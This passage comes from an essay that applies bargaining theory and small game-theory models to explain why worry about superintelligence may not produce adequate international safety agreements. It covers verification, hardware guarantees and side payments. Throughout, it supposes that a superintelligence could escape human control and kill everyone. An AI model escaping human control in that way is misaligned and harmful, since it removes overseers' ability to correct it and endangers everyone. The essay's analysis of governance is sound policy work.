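# Why concern about AI risk may not produce adequate safety agreements: bargaining failure and informed acceptance of risk

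## The claim, its two reasons, and a simple game that separates them

Artificial superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that would greatly outperform people at nearly every kind of mental work. Several American companies and at least one Chinese company have said they intend to build it. Many researchers, including some who run such companies, think a superintelligence could escape human control and in the worst case kill everyone. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives some of their estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the field's founders, has put the chance of human extinction at 10 to 20%. Elon Musk has put it as high as 20%, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

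An AI safety agreement is a deal between governments, or between companies, to lower that danger. It could forbid superintelligence until someone shows how to control it. It could also require pacing, or deliberately keeping frontier AI development (work on the most capable systems) slower than it could be. Many people expect such agreements to follow once governments and the public understand what is at stake.

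Concern about AI risk may not produce adequate safety agreements, for two reasons. The first is bargaining failure, in which parties that would all gain from some agreement don't reach it or don't keep it. The second is informed acceptance of risk, in which a person or government understands the danger and judges the expected benefits worth it. The two look alike from outside, because in both cases development continues at full speed while everyone involved says it is dangerous.

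### From awareness to agreement

The hopeful expectation is that once people learn of the danger, they will want protection, and their governments will negotiate and reach an adequate agreement.

The machine-learning researcher David Scott Krueger makes about the best case for this view in a post called *Warning Shots: A Theory*. A warning shot is an event that makes a future danger visible before the worst has happened. Many people assume that governments will do nothing about AI until one arrives, perhaps an AI counterpart to Chernobyl or the September 11 attacks. Krueger thinks they are drawing on the wrong comparisons. With most hazards, politicians could wait for a disaster and act when public anger forced them to, because their own lives were not at stake. A single AI incident could kill everyone, including politicians, and a smaller one might not come first. Leaders who understand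 this should treat it the way they treat a possible war with a rival power. Krueger thinks they are held back by inattention or a lack of understanding, which minor incidents, public statements and even job losses can change. Krueger has watched concern grow for more than fifteen years, and very fast since the start of 2026.

This seems right about the early links of the chain, and it answers the lazy view that people respond to a danger only after it has killed someone. The later links have much less support. Krueger's favourite precedent is nuclear weapons. Governments saw what the bomb could do before anyone had detonated one, and after the Second World War the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete disarmament and differed only over the details, but neither ever disarmed.

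Alarm about AI may not even lead people to want protection from it. The 2026 post *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* lists conditions that a warning shot would have to meet, including backlash, which means the event has to turn people against further AI development. It might instead make them want more. Officers who see AI-written software let one drone beat ten may well ask for more AI, and after a cyberattack the obvious purchase is AI for defence.

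In *Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)*, Guest (2023), then at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, defined a risk awareness moment as the time after which concern is so high that extreme measures "become possible, though not inevitable". The post gives both bargaining failure and informed acceptance as reasons why the measures might still not be taken. It also raises the practical worry that if it takes the sight of very powerful systems to alarm people, catastrophe may be close by then, and treaties are slow. That worry is serious, but it concerns how fast institutions can move, whereas bargaining failure and informed acceptance could stop an agreement even with decades to spare.

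The word "adequate" matters too, because governments can nearly always agree on something. In the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, twenty-eight countries expressed concern about catastrophic risks from frontier AI, but the declaration didn't oblige anyone to slow down. An adequate agreement lowers the danger to a level the parties would choose if they could bind each other. A declaration or a hotline between governments may be useful and still fall far short of that.

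This standard judges agreements by the parties' own preferences. If two governments knowingly accept a 10% chance of catastrophe, and would accept it even if they could sign a perfectly enforceable treaty, then no agreement is missing by that standard, though everyone else on the planet may disagree. Economists call a harm or risk that falls on people who had no part in the decision an externality, and the risk from superintelligence would be a very large one.

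### An early statement of both reasons

Katja Grace's *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (AI Impacts, 2022) argues that knowing an AI system might end humanity would not reliably remove the incentive to deploy it, and gives two reasons.

One reason is an externality: a person can care a great deal about human survival and still take a small risk with it for private gain, because most of the loss would fall on others. Grace imagines a client who can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human one for $10,000. The client believes that using such systems is gradually disempowering humanity, and is troubled by this. But one more case adds very little to the problem, so the client won't pay thousands of dollars more to avoid it.

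In another example, with higher stakes, someone must decide whether to deploy the largest AI model yet built, and thinks there is a 1% chance that it will prove fatal to humanity. Cancelling the project would badly damage their career. They value humanity's future highly, but at less than ten times their career. The expected loss from deploying is therefore less than a tenth of the value of their career, which is smaller than the damage from cancelling, so they deploy. If cancelling would end their career, they would cancel only if they valued humanity's future at more than a hundred times their career.

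Grace's other reason is coordination. People who expect others to deploy the dangerous system anyway will see little point in abstaining, because the harm comes either way. They can therefore all end up taking part, even if each would have refused had the decision been theirs alone.

The externality argument fits clients and engineers better than presidents. A government's choice can change the total risk considerably, and its members would die with everyone else. Krueger relies on this point. But officials in their sixties can give foreigners and distant generations as much or as little weight as they like, and Grace expects that in many scenarios the danger would take decades to unfold after the decisions that cause it. Guest adds a selfish motive that could grow with understanding. Someone who believes advanced AI would bring radical life extension, and who cares mainly about people now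 alive, may want AI sooner even at a higher risk of extinction.

### Two states, four payoffs

A small game shows how the two obstacles differ and where one replaces the other. Its numbers are invented for illustration and are not estimates of anything in the real world.

Two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. If both pause, each gets 60. If either races, catastrophe follows with probability *p*, and then both get 0. If there is no catastrophe, two racing states get 70 each, because the technology is valuable even when shared, while a state that races alone gets 120 and the one that paused gets 20. When either state races, each state's expected payoff is its payoff without catastrophe multiplied by the chance of survival, 1 − *p*.

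| What a state can expect | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.3 | *p* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Both race | 63 | 49 | 28 |
| It races alone | 108 | 84 | 48 |
| It pauses while the other races | 18 | 14 | 8 |

Racing together beats pausing together when 70(1 − *p*) exceeds 60, so when *p* is below 1/7, or about 14%. Racing alone beats pausing together when 120(1 − *p*) exceeds 60, so when *p* is below 1/2.

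At *p* = 0.1 both states understand that racing carries a one-in-ten chance of ruin, and both still prefer it, because they expect 63 points from racing and 60 from a pause. Their risk cut-off, the highest probability of catastrophe at which a decision-maker would still go ahead, is 1/7. A pause lies outside the bargaining range, the set of deals that every party prefers to having no deal, so its absence is not a bargaining failure. Informed acceptance of risk rules out the pause, but weaker deals could still lie inside the range. Suppose a shared safety rule halved the risk to 5% and took one point off each state's expected payoff. Each would then expect 65.5 points instead of 63, so both should sign.

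At *p* = 0.3 both states prefer a joint pause, worth 60, to a joint race, worth 49, but they do not get the pause. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does: it gets 84 rather than 60 if the other pauses, and 49 rather than 14 if the other races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting regardless of the other's choice, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. To explain failures like this one, bargaining theorists look for a commitment problem, in which a party cannot credibly promise to keep a deal later, or for private information, meaning facts that a party knows about its own strength, costs or beliefs and may gain by misrepresenting.

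At *p* = 0.6, a state no longer gains by cheating on a joint pause, because racing alone yields 48 and pausing together yields 60. A state that trusts its rival to pause will therefore pause too. A state that expects its rival to race will also race, because racing then yields 28 and pausing yields 8. Game theorists call this situation a trust dilemma, or a stag hunt.

The higher *p* is, the less a state needs to trust its rival. At *p* = 0.6, a state should pause if it thinks its rival is more than 62.5% likely to pause. At *p* = 0.8 the threshold is about 22%, while just above *p* = 1/2 the state needs near certainty. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes the same point in general terms, arguing that the better mutual restraint is compared with mutual racing, the less reliable the evidence of the other side's good behaviour needs to be.

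If the other state is going to race, racing is the better response at every value of *p* short of certain doom, because the danger exists either way and a state that stays out also loses the race. This is a numerical version of Grace's coordination argument.

### What the numbers leave open

Several published models have a similar structure. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries choosing between normal and accelerated development of AI that can do most human work. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the expected gain from jumping ahead exceeds the shared loss from the added risk. If the loss is larger, it becomes a coordination game, in which mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable. Katzke and Futerman argue that a real race would be a trust dilemma, because a technology strong enough to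 give one state a decisive military advantage could also provoke a pre-emptive attack, destroy a state that lost control of it, or end democracy in the country that won.

The assumptions of these models rule out informed acceptance. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, somebody always develops the technology and its benefits are the same at either speed, so two countries that both hold back lose nothing. Katzke and Futerman give mutual restraint the highest payoff. If a pause has a real downside, such as delayed medicines or growth, informed states decline it when *p* is low enough. The 2026 post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, by a philosophy teacher, reports this result in a footnote as "deadlock", which occurs there when the benefit of winning is greater than the harm of losing. Whether this matters in practice depends on how large one thinks the benefits are, and people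 disagree enormously about that.

The same post shows that the prisoner's dilemma ends at a probability of catastrophe set by the ratio between how bad catastrophe is and how good winning is. Both are measured against the outcome where nobody builds. In the illustrative game, catastrophe is 60 points worse than that outcome and winning is 60 points better, so the dilemma ends at 50%. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, it ends at 10%, and if ninety-nine times, at 1%.

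So it would be a mistake to read a real government's position off the table. With the payoffs given, Hinton's 10 to 20% straddles the line between informed acceptance and the prisoner's dilemma, and the figures of Musk and Amodei fall inside the dilemma. Now score catastrophe at −480 instead of 0, which makes it nine times as bad as winning is good. Informed acceptance then ends at about 1.8% and the trust dilemma begins at 10%, so every one of those estimates sits at or beyond its edge. The people quoted have not changed their minds about anything. (Nor are they heads of government, and Amodei's 25% covers bad outcomes short of extinction.)

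The game's symmetry is also a simplification. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) concludes that so far only Washington seems to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. If Beijing wants something else from AI, the two sides have different payoffs and may not be playing the same game. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) doubts that going fast is clearly good even for a selfish player, which would weaken the case for awarding 120 points for racing alone.

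### What more concern can do

Suppose that a campaign of persuasion succeeds and both governments raise their estimate of *p* from 0.1 to 0.3. Neither accepts the risk any longer. Both want the pause, and their diplomats say so in public, but both keep racing because of bargaining failure. Someone who measures progress by what leaders say about the danger would count this as a great success, even though the race continues.

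If the estimate rises again, to 0.6, persuasion starts to help, because a pause can now hold. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result with a richer model, which fixes the risk from a racing winner at 15% and varies how bad a loss of control would be. For two equally capable states with a winner-takes-all prize and little technological uncertainty, its formulas imply that a mutual pause is stable once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Above roughly nine times, each state would pause even if its rival raced on. This cannot happen in the simpler game, where one racer is enough to create the full danger. In the richer model, the danger depends on who wins, and a careful state might still win.

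Roussel and colleagues also think that the perceived downsides of racing are growing, and cite open letters, polls and the new government safety institutes. This evidence is suggestive, though signing a declaration requires little of the signer. In a companion essay, *The Selfish Moratorium*, they grant that current investment and rhetoric suggest that major powers still think the benefits of racing outweigh the downsides, and that problems of trust and verification could block a pause even if this changed.

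Greater concern alone may also fall short because evidence that a technology is powerful enough to be dangerous also shows how powerful it is. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that governments convinced enough to take the safety risk seriously would also see that economic and military predominance was at stake. In the game, if the news that raises *p* to 0.6 also raises the prize for racing alone from 120 to 200, racing alone is worth 80. That is more than the 60 from pausing together, so the two states are back in a prisoner's dilemma. The trust dilemma now begins only at *p* = 0.7. Whether awareness helps depends on whether belief in the danger or belief in the prize grows faster, and the game does not determine which will.

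### Different obstacles, different remedies

Verification lets one party check that another is keeping an agreement. In the trust dilemma, it provides the missing confidence that the rival has paused. In the prisoner's dilemma, it can work if it exposes cheating early enough for the other side to respond, since a state that cannot get ahead unnoticed is choosing between 60 from a joint pause and 49 from a joint race. At *p* = 0.1 it doesn't help, because both sides would turn down a pause even if perfect inspectors could guarantee that both would keep it. Katzke and Futerman are hopeful about the technical means of verification but consider political will the more important barrier.

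One way to distinguish bargaining failure from informed acceptance of risk is to ask what a government would do if it could bind its rival. Katzke and Futerman describe a United States that sees a 10% chance that its own superintelligence would escape control and a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not. It ranks the two outcomes as equally bad, so it builds. In a sense this is informed acceptance, but the motive is fear that China will build one otherwise. An effective treaty would remove the 20% risk and, with it, the reason to accept the 10% risk. A government that wanted superintelligence for its own sake would build it even if its rival were bound.

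The two kinds of government can also face each other. Suppose a confident state believes that *p* is 0.1 and a frightened state believes that it is 0.6. The confident state races whatever the other does. The frightened state would much prefer a joint pause, but its best reply to a racer is to race, so both race. By its own estimate it then expects 28, where a joint pause would give it 60. Inspectors cannot help, because there is no agreement to inspect, but a payment might. The confident state values a joint race only 3 points more than a joint pause, while the frightened state would gain 32 from a pause. If the frightened state gave its rival trade or technology worth 10 points, the pause would be worth 70 to the confident state, against 63 for racing, and 50 to the frightened state, against 28. The confident state could do better still by taking the payment and racing in secret, since racing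 alone is worth 108 to it even without the payment, so verification would then be useful.

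## What bargaining theory says about states that fear the same danger

Political scientists have a puzzle about war that resembles the one about AI. War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments on the brink of it could both gain by agreeing beforehand to roughly the outcome they expect from fighting. Yet governments go to war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked what could stop rational leaders from reaching such a deal. His answers apply quite well to two states that both fear an AI race and race anyway.

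In Fearon's example, two states have $100 to divide. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each state (half of $100, less the $20), so both should prefer any split that gives each more than $30. The bargaining range runs from $30 to $70, and its width is the sum of the two states' costs. More generally, if state A would win with probability *w*, and war would cost A and its opponent *a* and *b* as fractions of the prize, both prefer peace when A's share lies between *w* − *a* and *w* + *b*.

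An AI race can take the place of the war in this reasoning. Suppose the benefits of advanced AI are worth 100 points, and that in a race A has a 60% chance of winning them all and B has a 40% chance. Each state also expects to lose 20 points from the danger of an unsafe race, say a 10% chance of something it rates at −200. A then expects 40 points from racing and B expects 20. If they could instead develop the technology slowly and safely and share the full 100 points, both would prefer any deal that gave A between 40 and 80. Now suppose both fear the race twice as much, so that each expects to lose 40 points from the danger. A then expects 20 points from racing and B expects none, so both would prefer any deal that gave A between 20 and 100, and the range of such deals grows from 40 points to 80.

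Shared fear should therefore make a deal easier to find, and two frightened governments that still fail to agree must have some further problem.

Fearon's proof that a bargaining range exists depends on war only destroying things, so that a peaceful settlement always has more to divide. The proof does not carry over to AI, because restraint may itself reduce the benefits to be divided. If the slow path yielded only 50 points instead of 100, the states' minimum demands of 40 and 20 would add up to more than that and no deal would be possible, which is again informed acceptance of risk. Fear still affects the bargaining range as it does in war. Doubling it cuts those demands to 20 and 0, and a deal becomes possible.

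The theory also treats each state as a single rational actor. Fearon sets aside leaders who misjudge how damaging a war would be, and leaders who benefit from war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. Fearon thinks the second kind matter a great deal in practice, and Grace's externality argument suggests that they matter for AI too.

### The reward for seeming unafraid

A government knows better than its rivals how worried it is and how capable its secret systems are. Such private information can keep states from seeing the bargaining range. If both states in the dollar example felt sure of winning the war, each would expect $80 from it, and no split of $100 would satisfy both. But ignorance alone does little to explain why bargaining fails, because the two states could compare what they know and both would gain. In Fearon's view, they fail to do so because each may get better terms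 by misleading the other.

States are tempted to mislead rivals about how much they fear the danger, because the less frightened side gets a better deal. Suppose the states in the AI example settle halfway between the lowest and the highest share for A that both would accept. When each fears a loss of 20 points, A gets 60. If B's fear doubles and A's does not, B will accept any share, so the range runs from 40 to 100 and A gets 70. A can also get 70 by lying. If it convinces B that it has no fear, B will think A won't accept less than the 60 points it expects from a race. The range then appears to run from 60 to 80, and the halfway point is again 70.

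B can use the same trick. If both succeed, A seems to need 60 points and B seems to need 40, which uses up all 100, though there are actually 40 to spare. If each also slightly exaggerates its chances of winning, with A claiming 70% and B claiming 60%, they appear to need 130 points between them. Two governments that badly want a treaty could fail to reach one this way.

States cannot solve this problem by asking each other what they really think. Fearon shows that when a state can say anything without penalty, it will say whatever gets it the best treatment, so its rival learns nothing from the statement. On 21 July 1914, the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but it had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had written three days earlier that there was "certain to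 be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

A signal is believable only if sending it has a downside that a bluffer would not accept. For example, states mobilise troops before a war, which can itself make war more likely. Similarly, a government that wanted better terms in an AI safety agreement might try to prove it was unafraid of AI by doing what a frightened government avoids, such as enlarging its biggest training runs or dropping safety rules. This would increase the danger that the agreement was meant to reduce.

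It would be hard to establish how common this is, because a government that hides its concern behaves like one that has none. States also have reasons to show fear. In a trust dilemma, a state reassures its rival by showing that it does not want to race. A state with new evidence of danger wants its rival to believe it, though the rival may suspect a ploy to slow it down, as Berlin suspected Russia of bluffing. And where researchers publish their findings and argue in public, a government will struggle to pretend to be unaware of the problem.

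A state may also be unable to prove its strength without revealing secrets. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders felt almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan could hardly have corrected the Russian estimate without revealing how it planned to fight. Similarly, a state that wanted to prove how good its secret AI systems were might have to reveal some of what made them good.

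Inspectors could help verify claims about strength by counting chips, but they cannot measure how worried a government is. Side payments could make this problem worse, because if frightened states pay confident ones to stop, every state has a reason to look confident. Joint research into the danger seems more promising, since it gives both sides the same evidence.

Even then they might disagree. Under Fearon's strict definition of rationality, people with the same information should arrive at the same probabilities, but AI researchers who have read the same papers still arrive at different ones. Fearon would attribute this to the limits of human reasoning in a complex world. That is plausible, but it means that a good deal of the actual disagreement about AI lies outside the theory.

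### Holding out for better terms

Even without secrets, two states have to choose one deal from the many in the range. The limits in an AI treaty could favour the American AI industry or the Chinese one, and each government would rather the other made the concessions. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, models this in two stages. First, each state holds out for the one it prefers of two possible treaties, and both are worse off without a treaty until one gives in. They then have to keep the chosen treaty, although each could gain for a while by cheating.

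A treaty is easier to keep if both states care about the future, if each can soon detect the other's cheating, and if having no treaty is very harmful. But caring more about the future also makes bargaining harder, because better terms bring benefits for longer and a delay matters less by comparison. In one of Fearon's examples, the better treaty is worth 20% more than the worse one, and leaders discount the future by 10% a year. In the slowest equilibrium, they agree within a year about 63% of the time, and the average wait is one year. With a discount rate of 2%, Fearon's formula gives an average wait of five years. Doubling the harm from having no treaty reduces that to two and a half years.

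An AI treaty could fix the terms of competition for decades, so this model predicts hard bargaining over it. Fear helps by giving states a reason to settle quickly, but that reason is stronger for some states than for others. In a version where each state knows only its own loss from delay, the state that loses less holds out longer and gets the treaty it prefers, and a state with the highest possible loss gives in at once. The states can find out which of them will hold out longer only by waiting, and a dangerous race may not leave them enough time.

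Fearon cautions that this result comes from a model with only two possible treaties. When states can make any offer and know each other's values, most models predict immediate agreement, though private information can still cause delay. AI governance leaves plenty of room for compromise over limits and schedules, and states can pay one another or trade concessions on other matters, so side payments seem able to remove this obstacle in many cases.

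The same article also implies that states have no reason to negotiate seriously if they doubt that anyone could enforce a treaty. Fearon expects such states to talk about verification, sign something vague or not bargain at all. Studies of actual negotiations find little fear of cheating, perhaps because states never began negotiating in the cases where that fear was decisive. Someone who judged AI diplomacy by its cordial summits could likewise underestimate this fear, since they would miss the proposals that governments never made because they thought them unenforceable.

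### Promises that will not hold

A commitment problem can prevent a deal between states that agree about everything, including the danger. Fearon imagines two gunslingers. Both would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. Threatening to stop cooperating in future, the usual way to deter cheating, doesn't work here because the victim may not survive to carry out the threat.

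*Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, argues that no rational state can choose to pause work on superintelligence, however dangerous it believes the technology to be. According to the post, the first state to build a superintelligence could end the competition for good, so threats of later retaliation would not deter it. Rivals also could not catch it in time, because forbidden research can look like ordinary software work until it succeeds. The post then applies minimax regret, a rule for picking the option whose worst possible regret is smallest. Under this rule a state should not pause, because it would lose everything permanently if its rival cheated, whereas getting caught cheating would bring sanctions or military strikes, which are bad but limited.

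A commenter objected that the cheat may lose too, because the AI systems might take control from everyone, and that a pause allows time for this to become less likely. The author answered that the prize would then be a lottery, and that checking for cheating would be no easier, since the threshold that matters is a level of capability, not an amount of computing power. The point about checking is fair, but by calling the prize a lottery the author concedes more than he or she acknowledges. The argument assumes that sole possession of superintelligence is worth more than anything a cheat could lose. If winning would probably lead to extinction, the cheat has more to fear from winning than from sanctions.

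In Fearon's own analysis of surprise attacks, a deal can survive the temptation to strike first if the advantage of doing so is smaller than the two sides' combined losses from conflict. Suppose 100 points are at stake in an AI race, and A would win with 80% probability if it broke the deal first but only 40% if B did. If each side fears losing 20 points from the race, A will break any deal that gives it less than 60 points, and B will break any deal that gives A more than 60, which leaves no margin around a 60–40 split. If each fears losing 40, both will keep any deal that gives A between 40 and 80. Enough fear can therefore sustain an agreement even without repeated interaction, provided the side that cheats expects to share in the disaster.

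Power can also shift openly, without either state cheating. Suppose an AI agreement would bring two states, A and B, 100 points in total, 10 this year and 90 later. They are equally strong today. Either could break off and race, or sabotage the other's data centres, and expect to gain 50 points but lose 10 in the process, for a net 40. Both would therefore prefer to split the 100 points equally. But next year A will have such a large lead that it could seize all 90 remaining points and lose only 10 in doing so. From then on, it will not accept less than 80, whatever it has promised. B can therefore count on at most 20 points from the agreement, 10 this year if A gives up its whole share and 10 later, which is less than the 40 it can expect by acting now.

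*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives the general condition. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what there is to divide minus the total the two sides could secure alone. In the example, A's position improves by 40, from 40 to 80, but the surplus is only 20. If greater fear raises the cost of conflict from 10 to 30, each state could secure 20 today and A could secure 60 next year. The shift is still 40, but the surplus is now 60, so a deal can hold.

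This may be the most serious of the causes in the case of AI. If AI systems speed up AI research, a modest lead could become decisive within months, which is the kind of large, rapid shift that Powell describes. Inspectors would not remove the problem, because B fears something that A will do openly. A longer future does not help either. In Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future*, which models bargaining between parties whose strength changes, it makes commitment problems worse. A treaty that prevented the shift itself would help, for instance by holding both sides near their present level, but the side that expected to gain from the shift would want something in return.

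Only one state can be first to build superintelligence, which makes the prize look indivisible. Fearon accepts that an indivisible stake could cause a war in principle, but doubts that many stakes are truly indivisible, since states can pay each other, take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done to allocate building contracts. Powell argues that apparent indivisibility is really another commitment problem. Two states that would each win a race half the time could toss a coin for the right to build superintelligence, which would give them the same chances without the dangers of racing. They do not do this because the loser of the toss could start racing anyway. A joint project or a share of the profits would divide the prize, but would depend just as much on states keeping their promises.

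Fear widens the bargaining range in all of these examples. But states can also have private information about their aims, and learning what the other side wants can make a deal less attractive. Powell points to Britain in the 1930s, which made concessions to Hitler partly because it was unsure what would satisfy him. As it learned more, it became less willing to settle. Two governments that compared their plans for AI might likewise find each other's intentions unacceptable.

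### What inspectors would have to see

The most detailed answer to the problem of secret cheating is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets out a coalition led by the United States and China. The paper appeared in the 2026 conference proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

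The draft would ban training an AI model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would require approval and monitoring above 10²². The upper limit is strict, because training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times as many. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility, with inspectors on site at first. Intelligence agencies would look for hidden chips by tracking supply chains and power consumption. Members could respond to an open violator with diplomacy and sanctions, and then escalate.

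*Why I Think Pause is Impossible* objects that limits on computing are not limits on capability. To address this problem, Scher and colleagues propose banning much AI research as well. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year, so without a research ban, states would have to monitor ever smaller clusters and eventually home computers. States would check compliance through interviews with researchers, whistleblowers and spying. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They admit that a sudden breakthrough could come with little warning, and that a method needing far less computing would defeat the scheme. They think their plan would probably suffice if governments adopted it soon, but expect delay to weaken it.

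Hardware could take over part of the inspectors' work. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses a tamper-resistant processor that would sit beside each AI chip and produce checkable claims about what the chip has done or will do. Each bloc would suspect the other of building in a back door, so the device could contain two processors, one from each bloc, and lock itself if their outputs differed. The blocs could also put one protective casing inside another. At the factory, inspectors could examine one device in a thousand at random, which would give them a 63% chance of catching at least one if 1,000 devices had been doctored.

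Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main impediment to arms control is the need for monitoring that reveals enough to prove compliance but not so much that it threatens the inspected state's security. If no level of access meets both conditions, two states can want the same treaty and still be right to refuse it. Coe and Vaynman first derive this for a case where only one side may arm, then show that the main results hold when both may arm. According to the seminar page for the Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, information used to monitor an agreement can also reveal a state's other capabilities or its targets.

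The trade-off looks severe for AI. A data centre that trains commercial models may also do work for the armed forces. An enemy would want to know its location and power supply, and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) are worth stealing even in peacetime. States also want to keep the civilian benefits of AI, a difficulty that *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes for nearly all technology. States therefore cannot simply ban the machines, and inspectors have to find out what each one is doing. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan.

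Aarne and Petrie's devices could ease this considerably, because a chip that reports only whether it has kept to the rules reveals little else. Inspectors would still have to check the factories and search for chips that lack the device, which requires access to places states prefer to keep closed. Still, an analysis published by War on the Rocks finds that arms control is possible even when relations are tense. According to the New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's later work, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), uncertainty about a rival's domestic politics, such as a change of leader, can enable arms control.

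Verification does not have to be perfect either. In the opening section's game, the chance of catastrophe is 30%. If both states race once inspectors catch a cheat, cheating leaves a state worse off when the chance of early detection exceeds about 69%. If the risk of catastrophe is 40%, a 40% chance of detection is enough, because there is less to gain from racing alone. Aarne and Petrie also conclude that agreements could be stable given reasonable parameters, though their model allows only binary actions and outcomes.

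The inspectors have to catch cheating early. The draft agreement leaves existing chips in place so that people can keep using today's AI, which means a state that expelled the inspectors could quickly resume training. Scher and colleagues note that dismantling the chips and the factories that make them might delay this by a decade or more, but at a much higher cost. Verification is good at exposing secret violations, but it is much less useful against a state that leaves openly because it has come to believe it can win.

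Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and they suggest starting with smaller steps such as transparency measures. They believe the will would come if leaders understood the danger. Understanding the danger may make leaders willing to negotiate, but they would still disagree over terms, and each would have reason to hide how much they wanted the treaty.

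### Paying for restraint

Payments can compensate a state that would otherwise lose from a treaty, and they can let states divide a stake that looks indivisible. It is less clear whether payments can stop a race. In a preliminary paper, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) ask whether the leader in a technology race could pay a laggard to stay out of it.

Money is a poor way to persuade the laggard to leave the race. If the leader pays in instalments, it will stop once it is so far ahead that the laggard no longer poses a threat. The laggard expects this and refuses the deal. If the leader pays everything at the start, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Sharing technology can succeed where money fails, because a laggard that receives some of the leader's discoveries can still re-enter the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep its side of the bargain.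 Stafford and Trager cite the precedent of offering civilian nuclear technology to countries that gave up nuclear weapons.

They find that such bargains can work without perfect monitoring, but that they depend on the size of the gap between the competitors. When the rewards for winning are high, the gap must be neither too small nor too large. For example, a laggard too far behind cannot force the leader to make a deal.

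This addresses one of Powell's shifts in power, since it keeps the weaker side from becoming helpless. For superintelligence, though, the leader would need discoveries that are valuable enough to compensate the laggard but of little use for building the forbidden system. Medical or self-driving software might qualify, but better methods of training general models would not, and the laggard may want those most. Selling it more chips has the same drawback, because the chips would change who would win if the deal collapsed.

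### The rest of the world

A treaty between two states may have to expand to include many. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) studies treaties that no third party can enforce, so each country must find it worthwhile to stay in. Barrett's later *A Theory of International Co-operation* finds that such a treaty can sustain cooperation among about 200 countries only when the gains from cooperating are small.

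Countries that would all benefit from restraint may still be able to sustain only a small treaty. Suppose there are 100 countries, and each one that restrains itself loses 10 points but gives every country, including itself, 4 points. If all of them did it, each would be 390 points better off. Three is the smallest group that benefits from restraining itself, since each member gains 12 points and loses 10. A treaty of three therefore holds, because if one member left, the other two would stop restraining themselves and it would lose its net gain of 2 points. A fourth member would do better to leave, saving 10 points and losing only 4, since the remaining three would still benefit from continuing. They could threaten to stop if it left, but the fourth country would know that stopping would hurt them too.

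If each country instead gains only 0.101 points for each one that restrains itself, restraint is not worthwhile until all 100 take part. The treaty would collapse if any country left, so all of them stay, and each is a tenth of a point better off. This is one way an agreement can have many signatories and hardly any effect. Governments can also create such an agreement on purpose by asking so little of members that nobody minds signing.

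The number of countries that matter for AI may be small. FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* concludes that when a problem involves only a few countries, cooperation should be able to bring significant gains, although this is by no means assured. Most of the leading AI development takes place in the United States and China. But Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if both countries paused, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. The two countries could therefore start an adequate agreement, but they could not sustain it alone.

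Barrett's result is also weaker for superintelligence than for pollution. One more polluter makes the air slightly worse, while a single state that builds an uncontrollable system could undo everyone else's restraint. A country able to build one therefore cannot leave the treaty and rely on the others to keep it safe. It may still leave to try to build superintelligence first, and that temptation matters more here than the temptation to free-ride. Countries with no prospect of building superintelligence give up little by signing.

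Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021), in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, are more optimistic about how large a coalition can be. They find that when members cooperate only partially, a coalition can be large and can grow over time from a small start. They describe a trade-off between agreements that are narrow, deep and long-lived and agreements that are broad but shallow. The draft agreement on superintelligence would start narrow and deep, and is meant to broaden without becoming shallow. It would offer other countries side payments, in the form of security and access to AI infrastructure, and threaten sanctions against those that refused. Nobody enforces the treaty among Barrett's countries, whereas the two strongest members of this agreement would do much of the enforcing, although nobody could enforce it against them.

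## What learning about the danger does to competitors in a race

Rivals without an agreement must still decide how careful to be. A company can test a new system for months or days, and a government can wait for better methods of control or go ahead with what it has. In economists' and political scientists' models of this choice, the effect of bad news depends on what a competitor learns from it. The competitor may learn that the technology is more dangerous than it thought, that the technology is more valuable, or that a rival is closer or further ahead. These discoveries can change its behaviour in opposite directions, and a warning often reveals both danger and value.

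### Trading safety for speed

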